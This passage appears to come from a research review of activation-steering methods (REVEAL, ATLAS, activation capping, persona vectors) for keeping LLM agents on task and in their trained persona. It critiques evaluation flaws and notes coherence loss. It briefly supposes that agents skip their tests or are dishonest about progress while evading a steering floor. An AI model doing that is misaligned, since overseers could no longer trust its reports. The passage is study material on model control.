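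| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 10.1% | 7.8% | 12.0% |

Steering helped the models solve five or six more of the command-line tasks. Written instructions to learn from feedback and avoid useless repetition helped less, and Gemma did worse with them than with no help. But the steering direction for these tasks came from 124 records of 33 tasks that were also in the test, so it may partly encode how to solve those tasks. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it on new tasks. None of their three comparison methods used a random direction of the same strength.

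*REVEAL* measures whether the agent succeeds, not which character it has, though one of its examples resembles a change of character. When asked to count the tokens in a dataset, the unsteered Qwen model identified an ambiguity about separators but answered without checking. The steered model compared the alternatives and revised its conclusion, much as GPT-5.6 Sol had done. This looks like added care, but it is a single case, and a model that takes more care to finish a task may not be more likely to admit a mistake or respect a user's permissions. The steering direction is also based on how a different model succeeds, so there is no reason to expect it to lead back to the target model's trained Assistant. A simple first check would be to measure the direction's cosine similarity with the target's Assistant Axis.

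### Holding an agent to its task and role

*Drift No More* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) addresses drift more directly. Its method, ATLAS, is for teams of agents with assigned roles, such as planner, memory writer or safety checker. It is meant to keep each agent's activations close to three "anchors": the task, the agent's role, and the current state of the shared work.

In a preliminary study, Pramanik and colleagues examined 14,832 turns from 200 conversations among ten agents, all running on Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.5 was the main judge of whether each turn was coherent or had drifted. The activations' similarity to the anchors averaged about 0.80 on coherent turns and 0.43 on drifted ones, and the drop was almost equally large for all three anchors. The researchers conclude that losing the task, the role and the state are one underlying failure. But similarity could also fall simply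 because a turn that wanders off the subject contains different words from a description of the task, whether or not the agent has lost its role.

To build an anchor, the method feeds the model a text, such as a description of the role, and finds the main directions in the resulting activations. It then combines the directions for all three anchors into a matrix *K*, which gives more weight to directions they share. Each activation changes according to

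h ← h + αKh

ATLAS strengthens the components that the activation already has along the anchor directions. By default, each application increases a component by at most 15%, so a component of 3 could rise to at most 3.45, whereas capping with a floor of 5 would raise it to 5. A component of zero stays at zero, and a negative one becomes more negative. So ATLAS, unlike capping, cannot restore a component that has disappeared from the activation. It also updates the anchor for the shared state after each turn, so that old information fades.

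In a team of twelve, agents with ATLAS stayed consistent with their roles 93.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the best alternative. The same team averaged 54.1% on a test of long-term memory, while the strongest competing method averaged 49.3%. Removing the steering from ATLAS, but keeping its memory, role instructions and monitoring, lowered the average by 2.0 points, to 52.1%. More than half of the advantage therefore came from parts of the system other than steering. Steering with only one or two of the anchors was worse than not steering. In a separate test, removing the anchor directions from the activations lowered the score by 7.2 points, compared with 0.8 for an equal number of random directions, so the anchor directions do affect performance.

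ATLAS comes closer than *REVEAL* to restoring a persona, because it includes a role and measures whether the agent keeps to it. But a developer assigns that role in text, and it is not the Assistant that post-training produced. An agent could keep perfectly to the role of planner and still be dishonest about its progress. An anchor text could instead describe the trained Assistant, but the method would then hold the model near its representation of that description, which might differ from its activations when it behaves as the Assistant.

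### Lost coherence, and tests that miss it

Steering can also make a model's answers less coherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B along persona vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, and had a judge model score each answer for the trait and for coherence. Coherence collapsed steeply, and at lower strengths, when they steered towards an extreme trait. It declined more gradually when they steered away from the trait, towards neutral answers. Steering towards the Assistant is probably more like steering towards neutral answers, since it moves the model towards text that it often writes.

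Standard tests mostly failed to detect the damage. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, did not reliably track the loss of coherence either. IFEval scores fell modestly, but only after coherence had begun to collapse. Two of the four tests used to evaluate activation capping were IFEval and a version of MMLU, so the good results on them are less reassuring than they appear. The mathematics test is more informative, because a model rarely reaches the right answer when its reasoning is incoherent. Capping may do less harm than the constant steering Izawa and colleagues tested, because it leaves the activations at many tokens unchanged. In an agent, though, small losses could accumulate, since each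 response becomes part of the input for the next.

Izawa and colleagues reduced the problem by steering a few attention heads, the components of a transformer's layers that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each model, three heads in a single layer contributed most to all the persona vectors. Steering only those heads still produced the traits, with less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream, which combines everything the model is processing.

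Izawa and colleagues call these heads Style Modulation Heads because they mainly affect style and have little effect on the facts a model states or on how well it follows instructions. If the vectors for evil and sycophancy work largely through heads like these, steering along a persona vector may mostly change how a model expresses itself, as it sometimes did in Sun and Zhang's games. To learn whether the Assistant Axis works the same way, researchers would have to repeat the search for heads with that axis, then measure what a steered agent does as well as how it writes.

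### Legitimate roles and access to activations

A floor on the Assistant Axis keeps a model away from harmless characters as well as harmful ones. Because *angel* and *demon* are about equally far from the Assistant, a floor that blocks one will tend to block the other. This may not matter much for a coding agent, since *debugger* and *reviewer* are near the Assistant. It would matter more for an agent that writes dialogue for a game, or one that imitates a fraudster to train bank staff. The four ability tests would not reveal this loss, because none requires the model to stay in a role.

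The floor could also work against a developer's choice of persona. When the description of Paul was missing in Fraile Navarro's experiment, the agent went back to being Claude. Pushing activations towards the default Assistant could encourage the same reversion even with the description in place. An operator could set a lower floor for agents with an assigned character, but would have to measure the character's usual range first. A floor also doesn't prevent misconduct that occurs above it. An agent that skips its tests while writing calm technical prose might never trigger the correction.

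All these methods change activations during a run, so users of a commercial agent such as Claude Code cannot apply them. These users can change only the text the model receives, for example by inserting a short reminder like the one in *ContextEcho*.
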